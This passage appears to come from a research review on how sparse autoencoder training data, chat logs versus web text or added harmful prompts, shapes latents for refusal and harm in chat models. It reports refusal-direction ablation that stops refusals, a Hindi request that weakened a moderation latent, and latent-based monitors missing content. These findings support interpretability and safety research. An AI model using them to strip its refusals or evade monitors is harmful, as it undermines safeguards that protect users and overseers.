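For refusal, though, the method is limited because the second dictionary can only learn directions still present in the first one's error. If the first dictionary reconstructs the refusal state well by combining several latents, little of that state remains in the error, and training does not push the second dictionary to learn a single refusal latent. The method is much more useful for a concept the first dictionary misses entirely than for one it spreads over many latents.

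If the original dictionary was trained with an $L_1$ penalty, the penalty shrinks its latents and leaves a piece of length $\lambda/2$ in the error every time a concept appears. A second dictionary could use its latents to represent these leftovers, duplicating the first dictionary's directions. A TopK dictionary should leave less of this error because it doesn't need an $L_1$ penalty.

### Responses and chat formatting

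SAE developers also have to decide whether to include responses or train on prompts alone. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes an SAE trained only on the prompts from chat logs. With this kind of data, the refusal state appears mainly on the few control tokens after each request. If there are five control tokens, including a 60-token refusal would add twelve times as many tokens, many of which would carry information about the refusal.

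But the dictionary may learn more from the extra tokens about the wording of refusals than about the decision to refuse. Models reuse the same phrases when they refuse. Habibi and colleagues measured refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by the probability of the words "I can't", which covered about 88% of its refusals. A latent for that opening phrase would help reconstruct thousands of responses but would be useless for detecting a refusal before it begins. Morise, whose mixture included responses, examined the ten latents that contributed most to a safety steering vector. Some activated on typical openings of refusals or compliant answers, and others on polite phrases such as thanks for sharing.

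Morise's mixture presumably included the responses that accompany WildJailbreak's plain harmful requests, as well as the requests themselves. Morise took one activation from every 32 tokens, and these texts produced about 23 activations each. A request of a sentence or two would yield one or two at most.

Those responses do not have to come from the model under study. WildChat's replies are from ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from many models. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a reply cannot change the activations on the request before it or on the control tokens in between. When Phi-3 Mini processes the opening of a WildChat conversation, its activations just before the reply reflect its own tendency to refuse, even if ChatGPT complied.

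The choice does matter from the reply onwards, including in any later turns. If the reply complies, the model processes a conversation in which an assistant has already agreed to help, which might seldom happen if the model wrote its own replies. Morise deliberately created such conversations, using a version of Dolphin-Mistral-24B, a model with less safety training than most, to write the responses. The final set had two unsafe and two safe responses to each of 3,958 prompts, which gives a dictionary examples of both compliance and refusal for the same request. Some of the resulting latents could also reflect how Dolphin-Mistral writes.

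Generating responses with the studied model avoids this problem, but it takes more compute and yields few examples of behavior the model rarely shows. A harmful prompt also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts that Habibi and colleagues tested. At that rate, about 42,000 of their 67,109 harmful training prompts would lead to refusals and 25,000 to compliance. Researchers who design a mixture to find a refusal latent should report how many refusals it contains, as well as how many harmful prompts.

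Control tokens appear in the training data only if it is chat-formatted. O'Brien and colleagues wrapped every example in Phi-3 Mini's chat template, including the FineWeb passages. About 16,000 of the 2.6 million examples were refusals, so only about one in 160 would have had a refusal state on its control tokens. The rest would still train the dictionary on those tokens after ordinary text, which should help it separate the refusal from the template.

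A recipe can include the template and still lose most of this information. Morise divided each text into windows of 32 tokens and averaged the activations on the last four tokens of each window. If a run of five control tokens falls at a random position, it overlaps those four tokens only a quarter of the time. All four are control tokens about 6% of the time, and in the remaining overlaps the average blends the refusal state with neighbouring words. Averaging may help a dictionary represent broad topics, but it is poor for learning something that is clearest on one or two tokens.

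### When the added text is too narrow

Oversampling can also go too far. Consider two kinds of harmful request, equally common, which share a component for harm in general and differ in subject:

$$x_{\text{drugs}} = (1,\ 0.5,\ 0), \qquad x_{\text{weapons}} = (1,\ 0,\ 0.5)$$

Suppose a TopK dictionary can activate one latent per request. With no latent for these two requests, each leaves a squared error of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. The best single latent points halfway between them, along $(1,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$, and reduces the error for each to 0.125. Replacing it with two latents, one for drugs and one for weapons, reduces the error to zero.

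The single latent therefore reduces the loss by 1.125 per request, and splitting it reduces the loss by a further 0.125, one ninth as much. If harmful requests are just common enough to justify one latent, they must be nine times as common to justify a second. Oversampling them beyond that point makes the dictionary less useful for general detection, because separate latents for drugs and weapons replace the one for harmful requests. The factor of nine depends on the vectors chosen here. The more the subjects differ, the less common harmful requests need to be for the latent to split. A TopK dictionary that can use two latents per request might keep the shared latent and add one for each subject.

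Splitting is useful to someone who wants latents for categories of harm. The risk is that latents split along accidental lines, such as the phrasing of the prompts. Anthropic's San Francisco latent split as its dictionaries grew, and a dictionary trained almost entirely on harmful prompts similarly has more latents than it needs for that subject. Habibi and colleagues had about 11 prompts per latent, compared with about 105 examples per latent in the mixture for Phi-3 Mini.

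Some of the labels in their dictionary look like neighbouring pieces of one category. One latent responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and another to stereotypes of protected groups as inferior. But even with the narrow mixture, at least one latent is not specific, responding both to requests for conspiracy theories and to harmless requests to pick out the subject line of an email. Without a second dictionary trained on broader text, it's hard to tell how much the choice of prompts contributed to either effect.

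Narrow data also makes it easy to mistake style for harm. Alpaca supplied roughly three quarters of the harmless prompts, while nearly all the harmful ones came from WildJailbreak, and the two collections differ in length and tone. Habibi and colleagues warn that a latent that separates the two groups might respond to imperative phrasing or a formal register rather than to harm. The harmless WildJailbreak prompts are the best protection because they share a style with the harmful ones, but they were a minority of the harmless prompts. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one from the same collection would remove much of the problem.

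A maker could also check a collection's variety before training on it. Li and colleagues offer a measure for a related purpose, which they call feature activation coverage. They take the latents relevant to a task that activate somewhere in a large reference collection, and compute the fraction that also activate in a smaller dataset:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant latents active in the dataset}}{\text{relevant latents active in the reference collection}}$$

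Li and colleagues used 8,637 reference examples from HH-RLHF to find 214 toxicity-related latents that never activated on their initial dataset, then generated new prompts to activate them. The same calculation could show that a set of 10,000 jailbreaks keeps activating the same few latents and so adds less variety than its size suggests. But it needs an existing dictionary and can count only the latents in that dictionary. If a dictionary trained on web text has no latent for a type of jailbreak framing, the coverage score will be the same whether or not the collection includes that framing.

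## Do dictionaries trained on real chat logs represent refusal better?

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two dictionaries on one small chat model, and the one trained on chat logs represented refusal much better than the one trained on web text. Unlike the four mixtures above, the two dictionaries were trained on the same model and had the same size and amount of training text. But chat logs differ from web text in many ways besides their harmful requests, so the result is stronger evidence for chat logs in general than for harmful requests in particular.

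### One model, two training texts

Krzyzanowski first tried to express the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B in latents from Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries Google had trained on pretraining text, but the direction was spread over a great many latents. To test whether the training text was the cause, the team turned to Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They read activations just before layer 13 of 24, where they already knew of a refusal direction that steered the model well.

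Two dictionaries were trained on 400 million tokens each, one from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both used the standard ReLU design, with 32,768 latents and identical training settings. The text in both datasets was formatted with Qwen's chat template. Each Pile passage replaced a user's message and was followed by the control tokens that open the assistant's turn, but no reply. The chat logs kept their replies. The Pile dictionary's training data therefore included the control tokens, but they seldom followed a request of any kind.

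Kissane and colleagues first tested both dictionaries on 20 samples of each kind of text. The last column below shows how much the model's prediction loss rises when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the true activation.

| Test text | Dictionary | $L_0$ | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat-log | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| Chat logs | Pile | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
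| Pile | Chat-log | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on, by about six percentage points of explained variance. On chat logs, the Pile dictionary increased the loss by 29% more than the chat-log dictionary did, but on the Pile, the chat-log dictionary increased it by more than twice as much as the Pile dictionary did. That would be a real drawback for a monitor that also has to process web pages and documents.

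The gap was much wider on refusal than in these averages. On chat logs overall, the Pile dictionary explains three quarters of the variance with only moderately more active latents, which by itself might make it a reasonable choice for a chatbot.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction from latents

Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction $r$ from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last position of each prompt. They then passed the same activations through each dictionary and subtracted the mean reconstructions. The decoder is linear, and its bias appears in both means and cancels, which leaves

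$$\hat{r}_{\text{dict}} = \sum_j m_j\, d_j, \qquad m_j = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[z_j]$$

The coefficient $m_j$ is the difference between latent $j$'s average activations on the harmful and harmless prompts. Every latent's direction $d_j$ was scaled to length 1 so that the coefficients could be compared.

A rebuilt direction can point the wrong way or have the wrong length. Cosine similarity catches only the first error, so they also measured

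$$\frac{\lVert r - \hat{r}_{\text{dict}} \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

which catches both. The chat-log dictionary did clearly better on each measure. It did not get there by using more latents, since on chat logs it had fewer active per token than the Pile dictionary.

An accurate reconstruction could still involve hundreds of latents, which would be little help to anyone trying to read or adjust refusal. To test for this, they ranked the latents by the size of $m_j$, kept the top $k$, and used linear regression to find the coefficients $c_j$ that minimise

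$$\Big\lVert r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, d_j \Big\rVert^2$$

With a single latent, the smallest possible relative error is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's direction and $r$. For example, a latent with a cosine of 0.8 would leave an error of 36%, and one with a cosine of 0.4 would leave 84%. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the chat-log dictionary's top latent alone.

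That figure may be slightly unfair to the Pile dictionary. The 32 latents with the largest $m_j$ are not necessarily the 32 that fit $r$ best together, so a more thorough search might find a smaller set. But they also computed the cosine similarity between $r$ and every latent in both dictionaries, which does not depend on the ranking. The best latent in the chat-log dictionary was much closer to $r$ than any of the 32,768 in the Pile dictionary.

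### What the latents respond to

Kissane and colleagues then examined the three latents with the largest coefficients in each dictionary. They looked at the passages that activated each latent most strongly in about 4 million tokens of chat logs.

| Dictionary | $m_j$ | Where the latent activates |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-log | 1.55 | Control tokens after a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat-log | 0.92 | The same, often after sexual content |
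| Chat-log | −0.79 | Control tokens after a harmless request |
| Pile | 1.18 | Control tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and sometimes control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Control tokens after a harmless request |

The third latent is nearly the same in both dictionaries. Nearly all the wrapped Pile passages presumably end without anything to refuse, so the dictionary trained on them had many examples of a harmless end to the user's turn and few or none of a harmful one. It has no clear latent for a harmful end. The frequency argument predicts this pattern.

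The labels are tentative. The researchers call their inspection shallow, and they used chat logs to label both dictionaries, so the first two Pile latents might look less muddled on web text.

The Pile latent whose direction was closest to $r$ is not in the table because its coefficient was too small for the top three. This latent often activates on or near harmful words, such as the name of a weapon, and seems to represent references to harm in general. Its coefficient was probably small because those words usually come before the last position of the prompt. So a latent can point roughly along the refusal direction and still be inactive when the model is about to refuse.

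To test causation, they ablated the direction of each dictionary's best-aligned latent at every layer and token while the model processed 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Ablating the chat-log latent reduced refusals more than ablating the Pile latent did, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself, even though the latent was learned without labels and the refusal direction was computed from labelled prompts.

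The ablation removes the direction $d_j$ whether or not the latent is active, so it doesn't measure how reliably the latent activates on harmful requests. The score also counts only whether the model refused, and this small model often answered badly even when it complied. The researchers read some of the replies to check that the model had not simply broken, but they did not measure its general ability.

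### The text mattered more than the model

The model a dictionary is trained on could matter as much as the text, so Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of the same model, with the same tokens, chat template and settings. Each explained about 80% of the variance on its own kind of text, much like the first pair. The team compared all four dictionaries with the chat model's refusal direction.

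| | Trained on the Pile | Trained on chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Weak | Best single latent closely matches $r$ |
| Base model | Also trained | Beats the chat model's Pile dictionary |

The dictionary trained on the base model's activations from chat logs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction $r$ better than the dictionary trained on the chat model's own activations from the Pile. Its best single latent was also closer to $r$. For finding a refusal latent in this model, using chat logs therefore mattered more than using the chat model's own activations.

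The base model may already have had a direction for harmful requests that chat training then reused for refusal. Its activations could also reflect the refusals that other chat models wrote in many of the recorded conversations. Either way, even the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had something close to a concept of refusal. This counts against the simplest explanation for a missing refusal latent, which is that the model has no such concept.

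The team also trained a dictionary on the user messages alone, about 100 million tokens. It still beat the Pile dictionary at rebuilding the refusal direction and on many of the other tests. The advantage of chat logs therefore does not depend on the wording of recorded refusals or on having 400 million tokens.

A rough calculation suggests why so little text was enough. By the threshold estimated earlier, a dictionary of this size needs about 600 refused requests per 100 million tokens. If user messages average 178 tokens, like the queries Li and colleagues collected, 100 million tokens contain about 560,000 messages. If 7.33% of those messages are toxic, as in ToxicChat, and Qwen refuses only one in ten of the toxic ones, the text contains about 4,100 refused requests, nearly seven times the threshold.

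On these assumptions, unmodified chat logs already contain enough refusals for a general refusal latent, and adding more harmful requests would do little for it. Latents for particular categories may have too few examples, since a category that accounts for 1% of the refusals would appear only about 40 times, well below 600. Sexual content is the only category that appears in the table of latents, possibly because it is a common reason for refusal in these logs. If adding harmful requests helps, it should help most with rare categories and unusual jailbreak framing.

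### How much of the gain comes from harmful requests?

The experiment compares two large collections, chat logs and web text, that differ in many ways. Chat logs contain far more questions and instructions. Their messages also tend to be shorter than web passages, so control tokens probably make up a larger share of the training text. These differences could help a dictionary represent the end of an instruction, where the refusal direction is measured, even if the logs contained no harmful requests.

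The five dictionaries can't show whether the harmful requests made the difference, because the team did not train one on chat logs with those requests removed. The Pile and chat-log dictionaries both have a latent for the end of a harmless request, with similar coefficients, so the Pile dictionary had learned at least something about the end of a user's turn. But it lacked a latent for the end of a harmful request. This suggests the harmful requests mattered, though three latents from each dictionary are limited evidence.

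An earlier project on Phi-3 Mini is consistent with this. For *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, neverix and colleagues trained dictionaries on text the model had generated and on OpenHermes and LaMini, two collections of synthetic instructions. According to Kissane and colleagues, these dictionaries required combinations of latents to compete with the refusal direction, whereas the Qwen dictionary required only one latent. This might be because synthetic instruction collections have the chat format but probably contain few harmful requests. But the two projects also used different models and different methods of choosing latents, and either could explain the gap.

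The team trained only one dictionary on each dataset, so the random starting weights could also explain some of the difference. The chat-log dictionary probably wasn't just lucky, since the base-model and prompts-only versions also beat the Pile dictionary. But all three comparisons used the same Pile dictionary for the chat model, so if that run was unusually bad, all three make chat logs look better than they should.

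The safer conclusion is that, at 32,768 latents on this model, the dictionary trained on chat logs had a single refusal latent and the one trained on the Pile did not. The researchers tested only the ReLU design at one width and one sparsity setting, and they suggest that a wider dictionary trained on web text might find such a latent. Others have since found refusal-related latents in some dictionaries trained on pretraining text.

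### Chat-log dictionaries for larger models

Goodfire, an interpretability company, had come to a similar view of chat data a few weeks earlier, with a much larger model. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes dictionaries trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using activations from layer 19 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Goodfire reported that dictionaries trained on FineWeb, or on a model without chat training, also had interesting latents, but that these transferred less well to chat applications. This was a qualitative judgement about general use, and Goodfire published no figures for the comparison and no test of refusal.

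Goodfire's researchers suspect that the control tokens are responsible, because many latents that affect a chat model's behaviour activate there. Goodfire had Claude label each latent from the text that activated it, and the labels for latents on control tokens tended to describe the tokens themselves rather than the information about the conversation that the model had stored there. If refusal latents activate there too, one could easily be labelled something like "end of the user's turn", and the usual method of searching the labels, in this case for "refusal", would miss it.

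Evidence for the importance of control tokens comes from the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web and chat text. They compared the lengths of latent $j$'s directions in the two models with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

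A latent that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one that only the chat model uses scores 1. The researchers called latents above 0.9 chat-only. In the version they trust, which uses a variant of TopK, 40% of the chat-only latents activated mainly on control tokens.

They also tested whether such latents change the model's output. They took the base model's activation, added selected latents along their chat-model directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

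$$h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's. Near the start of a reply, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap between the two models. Of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_j$, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only on the control tokens closed at least as much of the gap as that top half.

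This is encouraging for refusal, because a model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses. The crosscoder did less well later in the reply. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it captured.

The crosscoder also separated kinds of refusal that the Qwen dictionary mostly did not. One chat-only latent activated on requests for harmful instructions. Another activated strongly after a hostile remark about a nationality and not at all after a request for help making a weapon. A dictionary trained on a mixture that includes chat text can therefore learn latents for particular refusal triggers, but Minder and colleagues did not train a second crosscoder on web text alone, so these latents may not depend on the chat text. They also cannot tell whether chat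 training created a latent or only changed when an existing one activates. The base-model result from Qwen makes it plausible that the latents already existed.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary trained only on chat data. It learned a surprisingly broad range of concepts, including clusters of latents for biomedicine, physics and programming, which suggests that chat logs alone may not be too narrow. Before release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary because they were harmful or dead. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which McGrath and colleagues trace to parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

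So training on ordinary chat logs can produce latents for harmful subjects, though those latents may represent talk of crime as much as requests for help with it. The percentages are not enough to work out how many there were, because Goodfire did not count the dead latents separately. If a search of the moderated dictionaries turns up no latent for some category of crime, Goodfire may have removed it.

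When Goodfire added web text and other instruction data to the chat logs, the latents became more diverse, but far more of them were dead or rarely active. Many of the others were easy to interpret but seemed worse for steering. Goodfire conjectures that, with the total amount of text fixed, each concept appears less often, so a latent may become interpretable before it has had enough training to be useful for steering. Adding a small share of harmful prompts should cause little of this dilution, and a mixture with many sources may only need a longer training run.

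LMSYS-Chat-1M has remained a common choice. In June 2026, Anthropic described two dictionaries that researchers in its fellowship programme had trained on it for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. One was ordinary, and the other was trained on activations averaged over a whole turn so that it would represent the general character of a message rather than its individual words. Claude, as judge, preferred the averaged latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time. The ordinary latents were better for picking a turn out of a group of ten, with an accuracy of 95% compared with 74%. The researchers did not report a test of refusal. As in Morise's dictionary, averaging could dilute the refusal signal, because five control tokens in a 100-token turn contribute only a twentieth of the average.

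The largest public resource for repeating the Qwen comparison is *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained its dictionaries on pretraining text, then fine-tuned a copy of each for the chat version of the model. The chat data combined user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another open collection, with replies written by the Gemma models. Kissane and colleagues had suggested using the model's own replies.

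Google DeepMind (2025) lists jailbreaks and refusal among the behaviours that the chat dictionaries should help researchers study. The published evaluations don't show whether the dictionaries do help, because McDougall and colleagues ran the evaluations mostly on pretraining text. The chat dictionary in each pair is a fine-tuned copy of the other, trained on a different model and different text. Comparing the two could show whether the fine-tuned copy represents refusal better, but not which change was responsible.

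Fine-tuning also may not do as much as training from scratch. In *Domain specific SAEs*, Drori fine-tuned a general dictionary on narrow subjects such as high-school physics and found that the encoder weights hardly changed, so most latents would keep responding to much the same text as before. If the same happened with chat data, a latent for harmful words would still activate on those words, even if its direction moved closer to refusal, and would still be of little use on the control tokens. Gemma Scope 2's chat data is much broader than physics textbooks and may change the encoder more. Repeating the test with 64 pairs of instructions on its dictionaries would be an easy way to find out.

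## Does adding harmful or jailbreak prompts on purpose yield new latents?

Adding harmful prompts on purpose probably does yield new latents for narrow subjects of harm, judging by one informal experiment at Anthropic. There is much less evidence about latents for refusal and jailbreak framing. In the Qwen comparison, harmful requests appeared only as part of a general mix of chatbot requests. Other teams have added harmful text on purpose, and most of them found latents that respond to it, but only Anthropic described what its dictionaries contained both before and after the addition.

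### Anthropic's bioweapons text

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for latents specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found few, even in their dictionary with 34 million latents. The most relevant biology latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the autoencoder training mixture, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

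The frequency argument predicts this result. If synthetic text made up 0.1% of the new mixture and 1% of that text concerned dispersal, one token in 100,000 would come from text on that subject. This is 120 times the largest dictionary's threshold of about one in 12 million.

Those shares are invented, because Anthropic did not publish the real ones. It also did not report the number of new latents or the size of the retrained dictionary. The evidence is a description of a few top latents before and after retraining, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

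Some of the change could be random. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed that the starting weights strongly affect which latents are learned, and dictionary size also affects this. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant latents from Anthropic's 1-million-latent dictionary and looked for related ones in the 34-million-latent dictionary. By the author's own count, only seven reappeared. Safety latents evidently can appear or disappear even when nobody adds harmful text. Still, chance is a poor explanation for a shift towards the same subject as the data Anthropic had added.

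A bigger worry is that the test prompts may have resembled the synthetic training text. If so, the new latents might partly reflect that text's wording and respond less to questions that real people write.

It is also unclear whether mixing is the best way to cover a narrow subject. *Domain specific SAEs* tested other methods on textbook collections of 1 to 10 million tokens and says the results should hold for subjects such as bioweapons, but it did not compare these methods with Anthropic's.

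### Harm categories in a balanced dictionary

Habibi and colleagues trained their dictionary for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. To find the relevant latents, they ran 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through the model and recorded each latent's activation on the control token that ends the user's turn. They kept latent $j$ if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[z_j]\,\right| > 0.1$$

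Of the 12,288 latents, 75 passed. On average, 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

This threshold favours latents that activate often or strongly. A latent that activates at strength 5 on 2% of the harmful prompts, and never on harmless ones, has a difference of exactly 0.1 and narrowly fails. A latent for a rare type of crime could therefore activate only on that crime and still fall short of the threshold, so the dictionary may contain many more than 25 latents for harm.

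GPT-5.4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each latent based on the eight prompts that activated it most, the eight that activated it least, and six that activated it much more than they activated similar latents. According to these labels, the dictionary has separate latents for different kinds of harmful request, including harassment, fraud, defamation, grooming, violent scenes and several kinds of stereotyping. Other latents are labelled with harmless categories, such as trivia, word puzzles and office email.

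Two researchers scored 25 of the labels from 0 to 1. A label scored 0.66 if it named the subject of a clear plurality of the latent's top 50 prompts, and 1 if it covered more than 90% of the subjects. The average was about 0.76, so a typical label names the main subject but leaves out a good deal.

Some labels are less accurate. When a user asks for a story that portrays people with a genetic trait as inferior, the latent labelled as stereotyping protected groups activates at 1.94, while the one labelled as soliciting grooming activates at 5.0, although the request has nothing to do with grooming. Labels may be even less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, because about 84% of the 11,000 prompts came from the dictionary's own training set.

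Habibi and colleagues did not compare this dictionary with one trained on web text, because they wanted latents for tracing the effects of fine-tuning. Harassment and fraud are common subjects online, so a web-text dictionary for the same model could well have latents for both.

### Finer categories in Safe-SAIL

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present a much larger catalogue in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained TopK dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, on queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, which they have kept private for safety and privacy reasons. Their politics category includes religious groups that they class as cults, so the four subjects are not simply a list of what chat models refuse.

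To find latents for each subject, they used 10,000 pairs of queries. A language model had rewritten each original query to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. For each latent $k$, let $C_i$ be 1 if it activates on original query $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $D_i$ be the same for the rewritten query. The latent's score over $n$ pairs is

$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,(1 - D_i)$$

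This is the fraction of pairs in which the latent activates on the original but not on the rewrite. To compare dictionaries, Weng and colleagues counted the latents that scored above 0.25, a threshold they chose because it distinguished their dictionaries well. The threshold is also at least as high as the expected score of a latent that has no connection to the concept and activates on each query independently with probability $p$. That expected score is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25.

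They used a different filter to choose latents for labelling. More than 75% of a latent's activations had to be on originals, and it had to activate on more than 20% of the originals for the concept. The published collection has 1,758 labelled latents. Of these, 309 concern pornography, including separate ones for slang, content tags, site names and web addresses.

The number of latents depended heavily on the dictionary's settings. The table below compares six dictionaries trained at the same layer, five on the MLP output and one on the residual stream.

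| Activations used | Active latents per token | Safety latents found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 366 | 0.37 |
| MLP output | 200 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 505 | 0.34 |
| MLP output | 500 | 775 | 0.31 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 264 | 0.38 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0 | – |

The dictionary with 2,000 active latents reconstructed the activations best but yielded no safety latents. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the model's activation space, and that fewer latents represent them as the dictionary becomes less sparse. Counts of safety latents ranged from zero to 1,160 across dictionaries, so a count from one dictionary is weak evidence of the effect of its training text. A fair comparison would need a second dictionary trained on ordinary text with the same settings, but Weng and colleagues compared only settings.

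The label score in the table measures how well a label predicts the latent's behaviour. A reasoning model used the label to predict which parts of a text would activate the latent, and Weng and colleagues correlated these predictions with the true activations. They treat latents with scores above 0.2 as interpretable by a person. But a correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than 9% of the variation, so many of the 1,160 labels must describe their latents only roughly.

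### A refusal latent is harder to identify

None of the 75 labels from Habibi and colleagues mentions refusal, even though the model had a strong refusal direction at the same layer. The model refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts when they ablated this direction, and refused 15 of 16 harmless prompts when they added it.

The labelling method may have hidden a refusal latent. GPT-5.4-mini received only the prompts, not the model's replies, and its instructions gave a general phrase about requests for harmful content as an example of a bad label. If a latent activated before every refusal, GPT-5.4-mini would probably have named it after whichever subjects were most common in the latent's top prompts.

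Habibi and colleagues also tested whether the 75 latents together could predict refusal. They used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights, to estimate the log-probability of the words "I can't", and predicted a refusal when the estimate was above a chosen cut-off. The last column below shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Test prompts | Accuracy of the 75 latents | Always guessing the same outcome |
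|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The result in the top row is especially poor. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones, so predicting that it would refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one would be right about 81% of the time. The 75 latents did much worse, even though Habibi and colleagues had chosen them because they activated differently on harmful and harmless prompts.

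The regression may be part of the problem, since it predicts the probability of one phrase rather than refusal in general and has no constant term. The selection could also have excluded useful latents, because a latent can distinguish refused from accepted requests without differing much on average between harmful and harmless ones. These results therefore don't rule out a good refusal latent in the dictionary.

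They do show that a latent for harmful content can be a poor predictor of refusal. Most of the largest weights in the regression were negative, including those of several latents for harmful subjects. Llama refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that most activated the latent for characterising religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. The model appears to represent this content without reliably refusing it, which fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

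Weng and colleagues report weak evidence in the other direction. In the last layer they examined, a latent labelled as adult content requiring moderation had an activation of 0.41 on an English request involving child exploitation, and Qwen refused. On the same request in Hindi, the activation fell to 0.08 and Qwen complied. The latent could contribute to refusal, but several other latents for sexual exploitation were also weaker in Hindi. Weng and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that the model did not properly understand the Hindi request. Their preliminary steering was too limited to establish what most of the latents do.

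*Safety Dictionary Top-K* may describe a better way to find refusal latents. It documents a set of dictionaries built to study the weaknesses of language models. Half of the training text is SlimPajama, a web-text collection, and half is BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm. The makers replaced the original BeaverTails answers with new ones written by the model under study, and used that model's chat template. Each dictionary was trained on 500 million tokens, so about 250 million came from BeaverTails if the halves refer to tokens. That is more than ten times as many tokens as Habibi and colleagues used in their whole training run.

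This recipe should supply plenty of refusals written by the model itself. However, half of the activations came from the base model, so one of these dictionaries would differ from a chat-model dictionary trained on ordinary web text in both the text and the model used.

### Harm, topic and style

A latent that activates on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones may detect harm or any other difference between the two sets. If all of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones are about drugs, a latent for drugs will separate the sets perfectly, but it will also activate on a question about the side effects of a prescription. If the harmful prompts are long stories and the harmless ones are short instructions, a latent for long prompts will separate them equally well.

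For example, about a dozen of the 75 labels on the harmless side of the Llama dictionary mention email. The harmless collections contained many office tasks and the harmful ones presumably did not, so these labels probably reflect a difference in topic rather than in harmfulness. A latent that activates at strength 2 on 6% of the harmless prompts, all about email, and on none of the harmful ones has a difference of 0.12, which passes the threshold.

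Habibi and colleagues tried to guard against such latents by fitting the regression on several subsets of the prompts and re-examining important latents by hand. The subsets protect against chance effects of sampling, but they all come from the same pool of 11,000 prompts. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in style throughout the pool, they will differ in the same way in every subset.

They also report that one latent for harassment had only harmful prompts among its top 50 and did not activate on its bottom 50. The top 50 are useful evidence, but the bottom 50 are much less useful because almost every latent is inactive on most prompts in a dictionary that averages 40 active latents per token.

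The paired queries in *Safe-SAIL* are a better control. Each rewrite keeps most of the original's wording and format, so a latent for long prompts should activate on both versions and fail the test. But the rewriting changes vocabulary along with the concept. In one pair, the original describes a shooting game with terrorists, and the rewrite changes them to enemy forces. A latent for the word "terrorist" would pass the test, although the original doesn't ask for help with terrorism. Another original is a programming question written in the persona of a member of a banned religious group. Latents selected this way can represent a sensitive subject without representing a harmful request.

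Latents can also pick up style. Weng and colleagues examined three latents that activated on the addresses of pornographic websites. One responded to the sites' content, while the other two tracked patterns in the addresses. None was very active on the address of OnlyFans, although the model identified it with high confidence as a site hosting adult content. A monitor built on these three latents would therefore have missed it.

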